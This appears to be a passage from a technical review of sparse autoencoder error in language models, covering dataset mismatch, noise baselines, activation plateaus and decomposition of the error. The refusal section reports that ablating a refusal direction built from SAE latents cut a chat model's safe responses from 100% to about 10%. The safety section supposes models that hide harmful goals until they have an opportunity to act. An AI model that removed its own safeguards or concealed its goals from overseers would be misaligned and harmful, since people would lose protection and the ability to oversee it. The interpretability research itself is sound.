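Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, measured the effect of such a mismatch directly. They trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with the same settings, 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens each. One learned from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They then tested both SAEs on both kinds of text:

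| SAE trained on | Rise in loss on chats | Rise in loss on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 0.390 | 0.616 |
| The Pile | 0.502 | 0.280 |

On text from the Pile, the mismatched SAE raised loss more than twice as much as the matched one, and on chats it raised loss 29% more. It did worse in both cases despite having more active latents per token. The difference looks small when measured by loss recovered, which on the Pile was 97.1% for the matched SAE and 93.7% for the mismatched one. The figures are averages over only 20 passages and come from one SAE of each kind, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

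Using an SAE on a different model from the one it was trained on seems to matter less than using it on a different kind of text. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on web text in the base versions of six Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which had not yet been fine-tuned into chat assistants. Moving from web text to chats increased the fraction of variance unexplained by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. The Qwen2.5 models showed almost no change, perhaps because their original training data already included many conversations.

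Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, made a much cruder change to the model by removing half of the attention and MLP weights in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. They kept the text the same and found that the original SAEs performed only slightly worse on the pruned models than new SAEs trained on them.

These results suggest that an SAE for a base model can be a reasonable starting point for a chat model. McDougall and colleagues used this approach for Gemma Scope 2. They fine-tuned the existing SAEs on conversations that paired user prompts from two public collections with replies written by the Gemma 3 chat models.

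### Refusal in chat models

An SAE can lack an important concept even when its average error differs only modestly from another SAE's. Earlier work found that a chat model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its activations. This refusal direction is the average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones. A useful SAE for a chat model should be able to represent this direction with a few latents.

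Kissane and colleagues found that their chat SAE approximated the refusal direction much better than their Pile SAE, which needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single chat SAE latent. That single latent was active mostly at the end of harmful requests. The closest match in the Pile SAE was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seemed to represent harm in general. This is probably because harmful text is common on the web but harmful instructions to an assistant are rare, and an SAE with a limited number of latents gains little from using one for a rare concept.

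The choice of training text again mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data represented the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile.

Galichin and colleagues got a more favourable result with a larger SAE for Gemma 2 2B, trained on web text. They ran the chat model on harmful and harmless instructions, picked the latents whose activity differed most between the two, and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. The best single latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the true direction, but 64 latents together reached 0.51. When they removed this combined direction from the model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful instructions fell from 100% to about 10%, as low as when they removed the true direction.

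The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, autoencoders trained on web text had no single latent for refusal, but Galichin and colleagues show that much of the relevant information can still be present, spread over dozens of latents. A researcher who already knows the refusal direction may be able to approximate it from these latents, but one who inspects latents individually to find out why the model refuses could easily miss the information.

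### Adding a second SAE for a new domain

Retraining an SAE on specialist text can make it worse at everything else. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, leave the first SAE unchanged and train a small second one to predict its error. The second SAE receives the same activation x, but its target is the error term e. Adding the two outputs gives the new reconstruction:

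new reconstruction = x̂ + ê

Here ê is the second SAE's estimate of the error. In their experiments it had 1,024 latents, about five of them active per token, and learned from a billion tokens of chemistry, Russian or United Nations debates. They tested the method at layer 24 of two base models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen, the results were:

| Text | Explained variance | Loss with SAE spliced in |
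|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% → 71.6% | 0.935 → 0.767 |
| Russian | 45.5% → 72.5% | 4.716 → 2.060 |
| UN debates | 69.3% → 77.4% | 2.464 → 2.279 |

The first SAE explained 71.9% of the variance on general web text, so it was clearly worse on chemistry and far worse on Russian. The losses are not comparable between rows, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others, but the improvements put a lower limit on the original damage. Unless the model predicts Russian better with the new reconstruction than it does unaltered, the first SAE must have raised the loss on Russian by at least 2.66. The corresponding figure for the Llama model, with an SAE from another developer, is only 0.13. The damage from a mismatch therefore varies widely, and knowing only that an SAE was trained on web text is not enough to predict it.

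Adding the second SAE changed performance on general text by less than 1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the UN debates raised explained variance there to 85.0%, higher than with the new method, but reduced it on general text from 71.9% to 51.5%. A simpler method, which added 1,024 randomly initialised latents to the first SAE and trained only those, did about as well as the new method on the debates, with slightly more active latents. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the old latents fixed and training additional ones on the new domain.

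This remedy requires researchers to know which domain they need and to have plenty of text from it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) makes a broader case for SAEs trained on a single domain, arguing that general ones often miss the concepts a specific task depends on. Kissane and colleagues say they had hoped that researchers could train an SAE once and then use it for every purpose. If the paper's argument is right, that may not be possible.

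### Unusual inputs and safety

Safety researchers want to use SAEs to catch a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do harm, or one that has learned the wrong goal but shows it only in new situations. Examples of such behaviour are rare or absent in ordinary text and hard to collect in advance. Critics argue that if an SAE fails on passages slightly longer than its training examples, researchers should not rely on it in situations unlike its training data. They accept that the SAE could still be useful for other purposes, such as steering.

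Unusual behaviour may not produce unusual activations. A model that pursues the wrong goal in a new environment may be combining familiar concepts in its usual way, and an SAE that has learned those concepts could still represent what the model is doing. Ideally, an SAE would generalise to new situations as well as the model does.

Some evidence supports this reply. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* is about models that behave badly in many situations after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. OpenAI trained its SAE only on the base model's activations on ordinary documents, but applying it to chats with the fine-tuned models still revealed latents that control this behaviour. However, the SAE was large, with 2.1 million latents, and the researchers already knew about the problem they were studying. Galichin and colleagues also found that different latents were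 active in base and chat models on the same text, which fits the idea that fine-tuning puts existing concepts to new uses.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports tests of whether latents in Gemma 2 SAEs can identify questions that the model is able to answer. Latents that worked on one set of questions did not transfer consistently to others. The refusal experiments suggest that, even when the activations are not unusual, a concept that is rare in the training text may not get its own latent, however important it is to the model's behaviour.

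Researchers can calculate the reconstruction error on any input, so they can at least tell when an SAE is doing unusually badly. A low error is less informative. On chats, Kissane and colleagues' Pile SAE explained 75% of the variance and their chat SAE explained 81%. Researchers could hardly have inferred from this difference that only one of the two had a clear latent for refusal.

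## Is the damage larger than noise of the same size would cause?

Almost any change to an activation makes a language model's predictions somewhat worse, so a rise in loss after splicing in an SAE doesn't show that the SAE's errors are unusual. To check, researchers replace the activation with a random point at the same distance from the original as the reconstruction. If the random point does as much damage, the size of the error is enough to explain it, but if it does less, the direction of the error matters too.

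### Reconstructions against random points

A researcher first made this comparison in March 2024, using the early SAEs for GPT-2 small's residual stream. The text was 2 million tokens in passages of 128, the same length as the SAEs' training passages. For each activation x, the researcher measured the length of the reconstruction error, ε = ‖x − x̂‖, drew a random direction u of length 1, and replaced x with

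x + ε u

Noise like this is isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely.

Replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions caused a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large, depending on the layer, as replacing them with random points equally far from the originals. Loss rose two to four times as much. The whole distribution of KL divergences was higher for the reconstructions, so a few extreme tokens did not cause the gap. The researcher called the errors pathological and suggested that SAEs might be missing important parts of what the model represents.

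The gap was smaller for SAEs on the same model's attention outputs. Their reconstructions caused 0.9 to 1.7 times the KL divergence that noise of the same size caused, so in at least one layer the reconstruction did slightly less damage than the noise. The researcher had expected a smaller gap because an attention output is only one contribution to the residual stream. That explains why the damage is smaller, but not why the ratio is smaller, since the noise also replaced only one contribution.

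### Checks on length, accumulation and individual tokens

One possible cause was the shrinkage from the L1 penalty, which tends to make reconstructions shorter than the original activations. The researcher tested this in two ways:

- Scaling the original activation down to the reconstruction's length caused almost no KL divergence.
- Scaling the reconstruction up to the original's length made the KL divergence slightly larger, because it moved the reconstruction further from x.

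The damage therefore came from the reconstruction's direction, not its length. The L1 penalty could still have contributed. If it shrinks some latents more than others, it also changes the reconstruction's direction, and scaling the whole vector cannot undo that.

The SAE might also do more damage because it makes the same mistake at many tokens and the effects add up, whereas the random noise was independent at each token. To test this, the researcher changed only token 32 in each of 16,000 passages and measured the predictions there and at the following tokens. Both kinds of change did less damage than before, but the reconstruction's KL divergence was still more than twice that of the noise at token 32 and at the next token. The only exception was the next token at layer 11, near the end of the network.

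The gap varies widely between activations. For each of several activations at layer 6, the researcher compared the reconstruction with 500 random points. Some reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, but many did far more. A token's frequency had almost no correlation with its gap. The tokens with the largest average gaps looked rare because averages over a few occurrences are noisy, which puts rare tokens at both ends of the ranking. The best predictor of a large gap at one layer was a large gap at other layers, which suggests that some tokens are hard for all of these SAEs to represent.

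One early reply argued that the result might be good news for SAEs. If the latents had the right directions but slightly wrong values, the errors would lie along directions the model uses, and would do more harm than noise that mostly misses those directions. The researcher answered that, if this fully explained the result, every reconstruction should do unusually heavy damage, and many did not. Another reader suggested that the SAEs leave out some features altogether, while random noise leaves all of them mostly intact. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

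### How sensitivity depends on direction

The simplest objection is that isotropic noise is a poor comparison, because noise in most directions may barely change the model's output. The researcher also listed this as a possible explanation. A short calculation shows how much difference this could make.

Call the change to the activation d. A language model ends by computing a score for each possible next token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. A small d changes the logits by approximately

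Δz ≈ J d

where the matrix J holds the rate at which each logit changes with each number in the activation. The KL divergence is zero when d is zero and can never be negative, so it has a minimum there. Near a minimum, the change is proportional to the square of the distance. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) gives the resulting formula, in which p stands for the original probabilities:

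KL ≈ ½ Δzᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) Δz

Everything after the ½ is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability. If all the logits rise by the same amount, the variance is zero and the predictions stay the same.

In the earlier example, the probability of "are" fell from 0.8 to 0.6, so the gap between the logits for "are" and "is" shrank from ln 4 = 1.39 to ln 1.5 = 0.41, a change of 0.98. The weighted variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.98² = 0.15, so the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.08, compared with the exact figure of 0.09.

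Substituting J d for Δz gives

KL ≈ ½ dᵀ F d, where F = Jᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) J

The matrix F describes how sensitive the model's output is to each direction in activation space. For a given direction, doubling the length of a small error quadruples the KL divergence.

Now take an activation space with 100 dimensions. Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 10 along ten of them and 0 along the other 90, and compare two errors of length 1:

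- Isotropic noise has, on average, 10% of its squared length in the ten sensitive dimensions. Its KL divergence is ½ × 10 × 0.1 = 0.5.
- An SAE error with half of its squared length in those dimensions has a KL divergence of ½ × 10 × 0.5 = 2.5.

The SAE error does five times as much damage as the noise, although it is no larger. The imbalance could be much milder and still matter. If a model used half of its dimensions equally and ignored the rest, an error confined to the used half would do twice as much damage as isotropic noise of the same size. That ratio is close to the smallest one in the GPT-2 experiment.

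For small errors, the ratio of the damage from an SAE's error to the damage from isotropic noise of the same size measures how sensitive the model is along the SAE's error, compared with its average sensitivity over all directions. Any error that tends to fall in directions the model uses should give a ratio above 1. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that SAE training minimises ordinary distance, which also ignores these differences in sensitivity.

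The formula accurately ranks the effects of small edits in a real model. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tests it by setting single latents to zero in 303 cases, using a TopK SAE at layer 12 of Pythia-410M. The rank correlation between predicted and measured KL divergence was 0.997, compared with 0.896 when the prediction used only the size of the latent's value. A rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes are right, and an SAE's whole error can be larger than one latent's contribution.

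### Noise that resembles real activations

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) raised the same objection in a report on how strongly individual latents influence a four-layer model. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the directions with little variation may matter less to the model. Since an SAE learns to reconstruct activations, its latents probably concentrate in the more important directions, which makes isotropic noise a weak baseline.

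A stronger baseline uses noise with the same covariance as real activations. The covariance is a matrix that records how much each number in the activation varies and how the numbers vary together. In the worked case, suppose this noise has 45% of its squared length in the ten sensitive dimensions. Its KL divergence is then ½ × 10 × 0.45 = 2.25. The SAE error's KL divergence is still 2.5, so it does about 1.1 times as much damage as this noise, compared with 5 times for the earlier baseline.

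It takes some care to turn random activations into a fair direction for the noise. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel drew a random activation r with the right mean and covariance and moved from x towards it, along r − x. After a fraction t of the way, the activation is

x + t (r − x) = (1 − t) x + t r

At t = 0.3, the original activation, including every feature in it, has been reduced by 30%, and some noise has been added. Lee and Heimersheim (*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, 2024) point out that this is an unfair baseline for SAE errors, which need not subtract the original activation. They connect this with a result in *Circuits Updates*, where removing an active latent did much more harm than doubling it, though both edits move the activation the same distance.

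Lee and Heimersheim replace these directions with "mixtures", which are differences between two activations unrelated to x. They compare five kinds of direction:

| Name | Direction | Subtracts x? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Any direction, all equally likely | No |
| Covariance-matched difference | Random activation − x | Yes |
| Real difference | Activation from another text − x | Yes |
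| Covariance-matched mixture | Random activation − another random activation | No |
| Real mixture | Activation from another text − activation from a third text | No |

The mixtures have a second advantage if each activation is a constant plus a sum of features, which is the assumption behind SAEs. Subtracting one real activation from another cancels the constant and leaves only a combination of the model's features. However, about half of the mixture may consist of features with negative values, which may have little meaning in the model.

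At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim moved activations by the same distance in each kind of direction and averaged the KL divergence over about 2 million tokens. Directions that subtract x did more damage than the corresponding mixtures, and covariance-matched mixtures did more damage than isotropic noise. The two kinds of mixture had almost the same effect, so in this model, matching the covariance seems to capture most of what affects the average divergence.

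When they repeated the March 2024 comparison, SAE reconstructions again did much more damage than isotropic noise of the same length. When they replaced the isotropic noise with either mixture, the average KL divergence was generally close to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6 the match was good for SAEs with a range of L0 values. At other layers the agreement varied considerably, and a forum version of the paper leaves open whether this was due to the baseline, the SAEs or peculiarities of certain layers.

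The match at layer 6 did not depend on the length of the errors. Lee and Heimersheim perturbed activations along the error directions, up to a length of 101, which is more than the average distance of about 82 between two real activations. For ordinary SAEs, the KL divergence stayed close to that of covariance-matched mixtures throughout. But for SAEs trained on the model's output, it stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply.

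### What a fairer baseline changes

On average, SAE errors are about as harmful as the new baselines, which are changes of the same length that resemble the variation in real activations. This removes most of the reason for calling the errors pathological. The original measurements were correct, and Lee and Heimersheim reproduced them, but the fact that SAE errors do much more damage than isotropic noise is not evidence of a special defect in SAEs.

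A fairer baseline raises the estimate of how much damage noise causes, but it doesn't change the loss or KL divergence of the spliced model. An SAE that reduces GPT-4 to the performance of a model trained with a tenth of the compute does so regardless of how much damage noise would cause. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still lists this loss of performance among the main open problems with SAEs and describes the errors as poorly understood.

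Doing no more damage than noise is also a low standard. An SAE is supposed to keep the parts of the activation that the model uses, so ideally its errors would fall in directions that have little effect on the model and do much less damage than covariance-matched noise. Errors can also do as much damage as noise without being random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector.

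Comparing averages also doesn't explain the spread between tokens. In the March 2024 experiment, many reconstructions were far worse than isotropic noise, but many were not. Covariance-matched noise could do the same average damage as the reconstructions without reproducing the worst cases. Lee and Heimersheim mention their reliance on the mean as a limitation, and report that the baselines differed less clearly in individual examples.

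Covariance matching has another weakness in models such as GPT-2, where Delisle and Tan found that nearly all the variance lies along a single direction. Noise with that covariance would lie almost entirely along the same direction, which SAEs tend to reconstruct well. The result could therefore depend on whether researchers exclude the few extreme activations when they calculate the covariance.

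### Activation plateaus

The quadratic formula applies to small errors, and an SAE's errors may not be small enough. Heimersheim and Mendel studied larger changes by moving activations near the start of GPT-2 small further and further in a random direction. The model's predictions hardly changed at first, a region called an activation plateau, and then changed quickly. When they rotated an activation without changing its length, the plateau lasted until about 40 degrees. When they started from a random activation with a realistic mean and covariance, the predictions began to change immediately.

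They had expected plateaus because of a theory about superposition. If features overlap, each active feature also produces a weak false signal for many others, and later layers must filter it out. A threshold would do this. For example, if later layers filtered out any change of less than 0.2 in a feature, an error of length 1 spread evenly over 100 perpendicular feature directions would have no effect, because it would change each feature by only 0.1. An error of the same length along a single feature direction would change that feature by 1, enough to pass the threshold and affect later layers.

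This suggests another reason why SAE errors might do more damage than isotropic noise. An SAE that leaves out a whole feature concentrates its error in that feature, whereas noise slightly alters nearly every feature. This explanation is compatible with the one based on sensitivity, but it does not follow from the quadratic formula, which contains no thresholds.

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that moving an activation towards another real activation ended the plateau sooner than moving it towards a covariance-matched random one. They took this as a sign that the model is especially sensitive to its own features. However, both directions were computed by subtracting the original activation, and in later work with Lee the difference almost disappeared when neither direction was computed this way. In September 2024 Heimersheim added a note to the original report saying that he was less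 confident in this result and that the choice of baseline might explain most of it. This doubt does not extend to the existence of plateaus. A commenter had separately objected that the findings would hold even without superposition. Heimersheim agreed that they did not prove superposition, but thought that explaining them still required some form of error correction.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested whether artificial activations built from SAE latents behave like real ones. They moved real activations towards targets of four kinds, 1,000 times each, and recorded how far they had to go before the final layer's activation changed fastest:

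| Target | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 |
| Latents chosen to match both frequency and angles | 21.7 |
| Latents chosen to match frequency only | 24.8 |
| Covariance-matched random activation | 26.2 |

Here "frequency" is how often each latent is active, and "angles" are the angles between each latent's direction and the strongest latent's direction. The model responded to a carefully chosen combination of latents almost as early as to a real activation. But when the artificial activations were the starting points, the plateaus around them were less pronounced than those around real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues found that reconstruction error contributed very little to the differences between artificial and real activations. The choice of latents mattered far more at this early layer.

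### Evidence from larger models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the March 2024 comparison on a model larger than GPT-2 small. One reader repeated parts of it soon afterwards on the first two layers of GPT-2 small and the smaller Pythia-70M, and found that tolerance to noise varied greatly between layers. The original experimenter proposed that every SAE evaluation include the KL divergence from noise of the same length, but this has not become standard. The KL scores in Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench and in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) use zero ablation as the baseline, so they cannot show whether the error does more damage than noise of the same size.

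There is better evidence for plateaus in larger models. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions of activation space where small changes barely affect the output. Models with random weights do not have these regions. The paper shows that they appear during training in OLMo-7B, and that their boundaries become sharper with more training and in larger models.

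Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether such models are more sensitive to a change along one feature than to the same amount of change divided between two. They rotated activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction, or towards a mixture of two, and recorded the angle at which the plateau ended. They summarised the results with an exponent p. At p = 2, the quadratic formula holds and an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has the same effect as either one alone. Above 2, the mixture has to be larger to have the same effect. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

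| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as male and female versions of a sentence | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| The most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions optimised for a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Averaged differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Main directions of variance | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
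| Isotropic random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The averaged differences between random pairs are an especially useful control because they have the covariance of real activations but no consistent meaning. Their exponent was close to 2, so covariance alone does not explain the higher exponents for candidate features. For the matched prompts, the exponent was also above 2 in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested SAE latents only in Gemma 2 9B.

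The effect is small for two directions. At p = 2.28, an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/2.28) = 1.04 times as large as a change along one direction. If the same rule held for 100 directions, the mixture would have to be about 1.33 times as large. Sensitivity differed much more between single directions, by a factor of up to about 70 when the researchers measured the response by KL divergence. Isotropic noise is therefore likely to be a poor approximation of an SAE's error in these models too. The experiments did not measure SAE errors, so they don't show how much worse than noise those errors are.

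The covariance-matched baseline may also need rethinking for larger models. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared real activations with random ones of the same mean and covariance in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Real activations usually became longer as they passed through the layers, while the random ones often became shorter. At some layers, a test based on this difference alone would pick the real activation from a pair of one real and one random 96.5% of the time in Qwen 3 8B, 98.3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 99.7% in OLMo 3 7B.

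Finlayson and colleagues replaced whole activations, whereas Lee and Heimersheim added noise to real ones, so the result does not directly undermine the earlier baseline. But it shows that these models respond to structure in their activations that the covariance does not capture. The close agreement between real and covariance-matched mixtures in GPT-2 small may therefore not hold in these models, and a replication would need to test both kinds of mixture.

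## What is in the part the autoencoder leaves out?

The error term e = x − x̂ is a vector in the same space as the activation, so researchers can study it directly. It could contain concepts the SAE has not learned, concepts it represents too weakly, structure that a short list of directions describes badly, or mistakes the SAE adds. These affect the rest of the model in different ways, and only some shrink as the SAE gets larger.

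### Features the SAE has not learned

Training rewards an SAE for reducing its average error, so common features are worth more than rare ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this into a simple model. If feature i is active in a fraction p of activations, and the SAE gives it n latents, the total loss is

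loss = Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where Lᵢ(n) is the loss on that feature when it has n latents. Suppose every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength. One latent then removes nearly all of the feature's loss, and a second adds nothing. The best use of N latents is to give one to each of the N most common features and leave out the rest.

Even very large SAEs seem to leave out many features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

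Leaving out a rare feature does damage only on the few tokens where the feature is active, but on those tokens the later layers lose the feature completely.

### Shrinkage

An SAE can have the right latent and give it too low a value. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, show why an L1 penalty causes this. Take a feature that has strength g whenever it is active, and call the latent's value a. The loss on an active token is

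(g − a)² + λ a

which is lowest at a = g − λ/2. The penalty therefore lowers every value by the same amount. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 4 gets a value of 3.8 and loses 5%. A feature of strength 0.5 gets 0.3 and loses 40%, and one of strength 0.15 disappears.

Wright and Sharkey trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the six layers of Pythia-70M. In five layers, the reconstructions were on average 84–89% as long as the original activations. They then fine-tuned the decoders without the penalty and left the encoders unchanged. This raised the lengths in those five layers to 92–98% and reduced the spliced model's perplexity by 8–16%, depending on the layer. Correcting the length cannot fully explain the improvement, because perplexity also fell from 73.2 to 61.3 in the last layer, where the reconstructions already had almost exactly the right length.

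A short reconstruction is not proof of shrinkage either. In the toy case from the start of this report, x̂ = (4, 1.2, 1.6) is 2.4% shorter than x = (4, 2, 1), but scaling it up would only increase the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* uses a better measure, the number γ by which one should divide the reconstructions to minimise the squared error:

γ = average of ‖x̂‖² ÷ average of x̂ · x

In the toy case, γ is 20/20 = 1, so there is no shrinkage. The reconstruction is shorter than the activation only because it lacks e, which is perpendicular to the reconstruction. Similarly, a reconstruction with no shrinkage that misses 19% of the activation's squared length is 10% shorter than the activation, because √0.81 = 0.9. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, also produce reconstructions about 10% shorter than the originals, and missing features alone could account for that.

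An L1 penalty shrinks the activations of weak features by a larger proportion than those of strong ones, which gives the strong features too much influence on later layers. Uniform shrinkage would do little harm, as the March 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small showed.

### Wrong choices by the encoder

The encoder calculates each latent's value by applying a simple function, such as a threshold, to one weighted sum. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active together, no encoder of this kind finds the right code for every activation, even if a slower search could.

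An example from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, shows how this happens. Three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane:

(0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5)

Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has learned the correct directions for three features, (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5), and has no L1 penalty. The features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to the activation (0.17, 0.30). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and gets 0.3, 0 and −0.3. It sets the negative value to zero, so only the first latent is active and the decoder outputs (0, 0.3). This reconstruction misses a quarter of the activation's squared length, even though the decoder has all the right directions. Latent values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would have reproduced the activation exactly.

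Those values would still not be the true strengths. The three directions add up to zero, so adding 0.3 to every strength leaves the activation unchanged. The language model's later layers, like anything else that receives only the activation, cannot distinguish the two sets of strengths. Zero reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee that the latents match the features. Cui and colleagues find that their simplified SAE recovers every feature only when features are so sparse that two are almost never active at once.

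An encoder can also activate a latent whose concept is absent. Later layers then receive false information, which could be worse than receiving too little.

Encoder mistakes appear to cause only a small part of the error. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark replaced the encoders of SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with gradient pursuit, a step-by-step search for the best latents for each activation. With the same decoder and the same number of active latents, the fraction of variance unexplained fell by only 3–5%. The encoder's share of the error may be larger than this, because the search does not always find the best code and the decoder had been trained to work with the original encoder.

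### Dense signals

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They found that dense latents reflect signals in the language model, although researchers had suspected that they were an accident of training. Sun and colleagues took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect.

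Many dense latents form pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's value cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents for a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of signal:

- Some latents track the position of a token in its sentence, paragraph or passage.
- Some raise or lower the probability of all next tokens that begin with a certain letter.
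- Some affect how confident the model is. Removing one such direction made the predictions less spread out, mostly by changing how the model rescales its activations before the output.

They could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are only noisy mixtures of sparse features.

Dense signals are a problem for a sparse code because they use some of the limited number of active latents at almost every token. If the SAE leaves out a dense signal, predictions get slightly worse almost everywhere, which doesn't happen when it leaves out a rare feature.

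Delisle and Tan found that at tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs with 64 active latents used about 63 of them on features at least slightly aligned with the single dominant direction. The original SAEs left 12–33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Removing the direction from the SAE's input reduced the remaining error by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models, so competition with this direction usually explains little of the error.

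### Features with more than one dimension

A concept may also need more than one direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours along smooth curves or surfaces (manifolds). Moving an activation from the Wednesday average towards the Thursday average changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses this structure.

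A circle shows how much error this can add to an SAE's reconstruction. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reproduce every point on the circle with at most two active at a time. If only one latent can be active, the SAE has to approximate each point using the nearest of several evenly spaced directions. The average squared error is then 18% of the squared radius with four directions, 5% with eight and 0.6% with 24. Each added latent reduces the error by less than the one before.

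Michaud and colleagues worry that these small improvements on a common feature could reduce the SAE's loss more than learning a rare feature would. In their model, the frequency of the feature with rank i falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, manifolds take a growing share of the latents as the SAE gets larger. In a simulation with one such manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

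No one knows whether real SAEs behave this way, because the true values of α and β are unknown. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds whose points also varied in distance from the centre, adding latents soon stopped reducing the loss much. If real features are like these manifolds, the problem may not arise.

### Error that the SAE adds

Engels and colleagues combine these possibilities in a model of the error:

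e = unlearned features + dense structure + introduced error

Introduced error is the difference between what the learned features contribute to the activation and what the SAE puts in their place. It includes shrinkage, encoder mistakes and latents with slightly wrong directions. For example, if "doctor" and "hospital" often occur together, an SAE might learn a single latent for both. On a text about a doctor at home, the reconstruction would then contain some "hospital", and later layers would receive a concept that was not in the original activation.

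Introduced error can also stay hidden until someone edits the latents. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs often reconstruct the dominant direction from dozens of latents that point only partly along it and whose other components cancel. Setting one of these latents to zero breaks the cancellation. In four models, removing only the latent's component outside the dominant direction raised loss by 88–100% as much as removing its whole contribution. Such a latent can look very important even if it does not represent a concept.

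### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues could not observe these sources separately, so they tested how much of the error a linear function of the original activation can predict. They used the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and the similar Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 247,000 activations from 300 passages, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each because SAEs reconstruct those more easily. They fitted the functions on 150,000 activations and tested them on the rest.

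They began with the size of the error, looking for a vector a such that

a · x ≈ ‖e‖²

The best vector explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. It did worse in the first few layers and much worse in the last few. In most layers, simpler predictors such as the token's identity, the activation's length or the number of active latents were much worse than this vector.

An example shows how a linear function can predict a squared length. Suppose the SAE has not learned two features with perpendicular directions y₁ and y₂, each of length 1, which have strengths 3 and 1 whenever they are active. Let a = 3y₁ + y₂. If both are active, a · x is 9 + 1 = 10, which is also the squared length of the error. If only one is active, a · x is 9 or 1, which again equals the squared length. The prediction is less exact when directions overlap or strengths vary, but the result is still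 what we would expect if much of the error consists of unlearned features.

Engels and colleagues then tried to predict the whole error vector with a matrix B. This divides the error into two parts:

linear error = B x

nonlinear error = e − B x

The linear part accounted for 15–72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. The share was lower for SAEs with more latents, and for those with more active latents.

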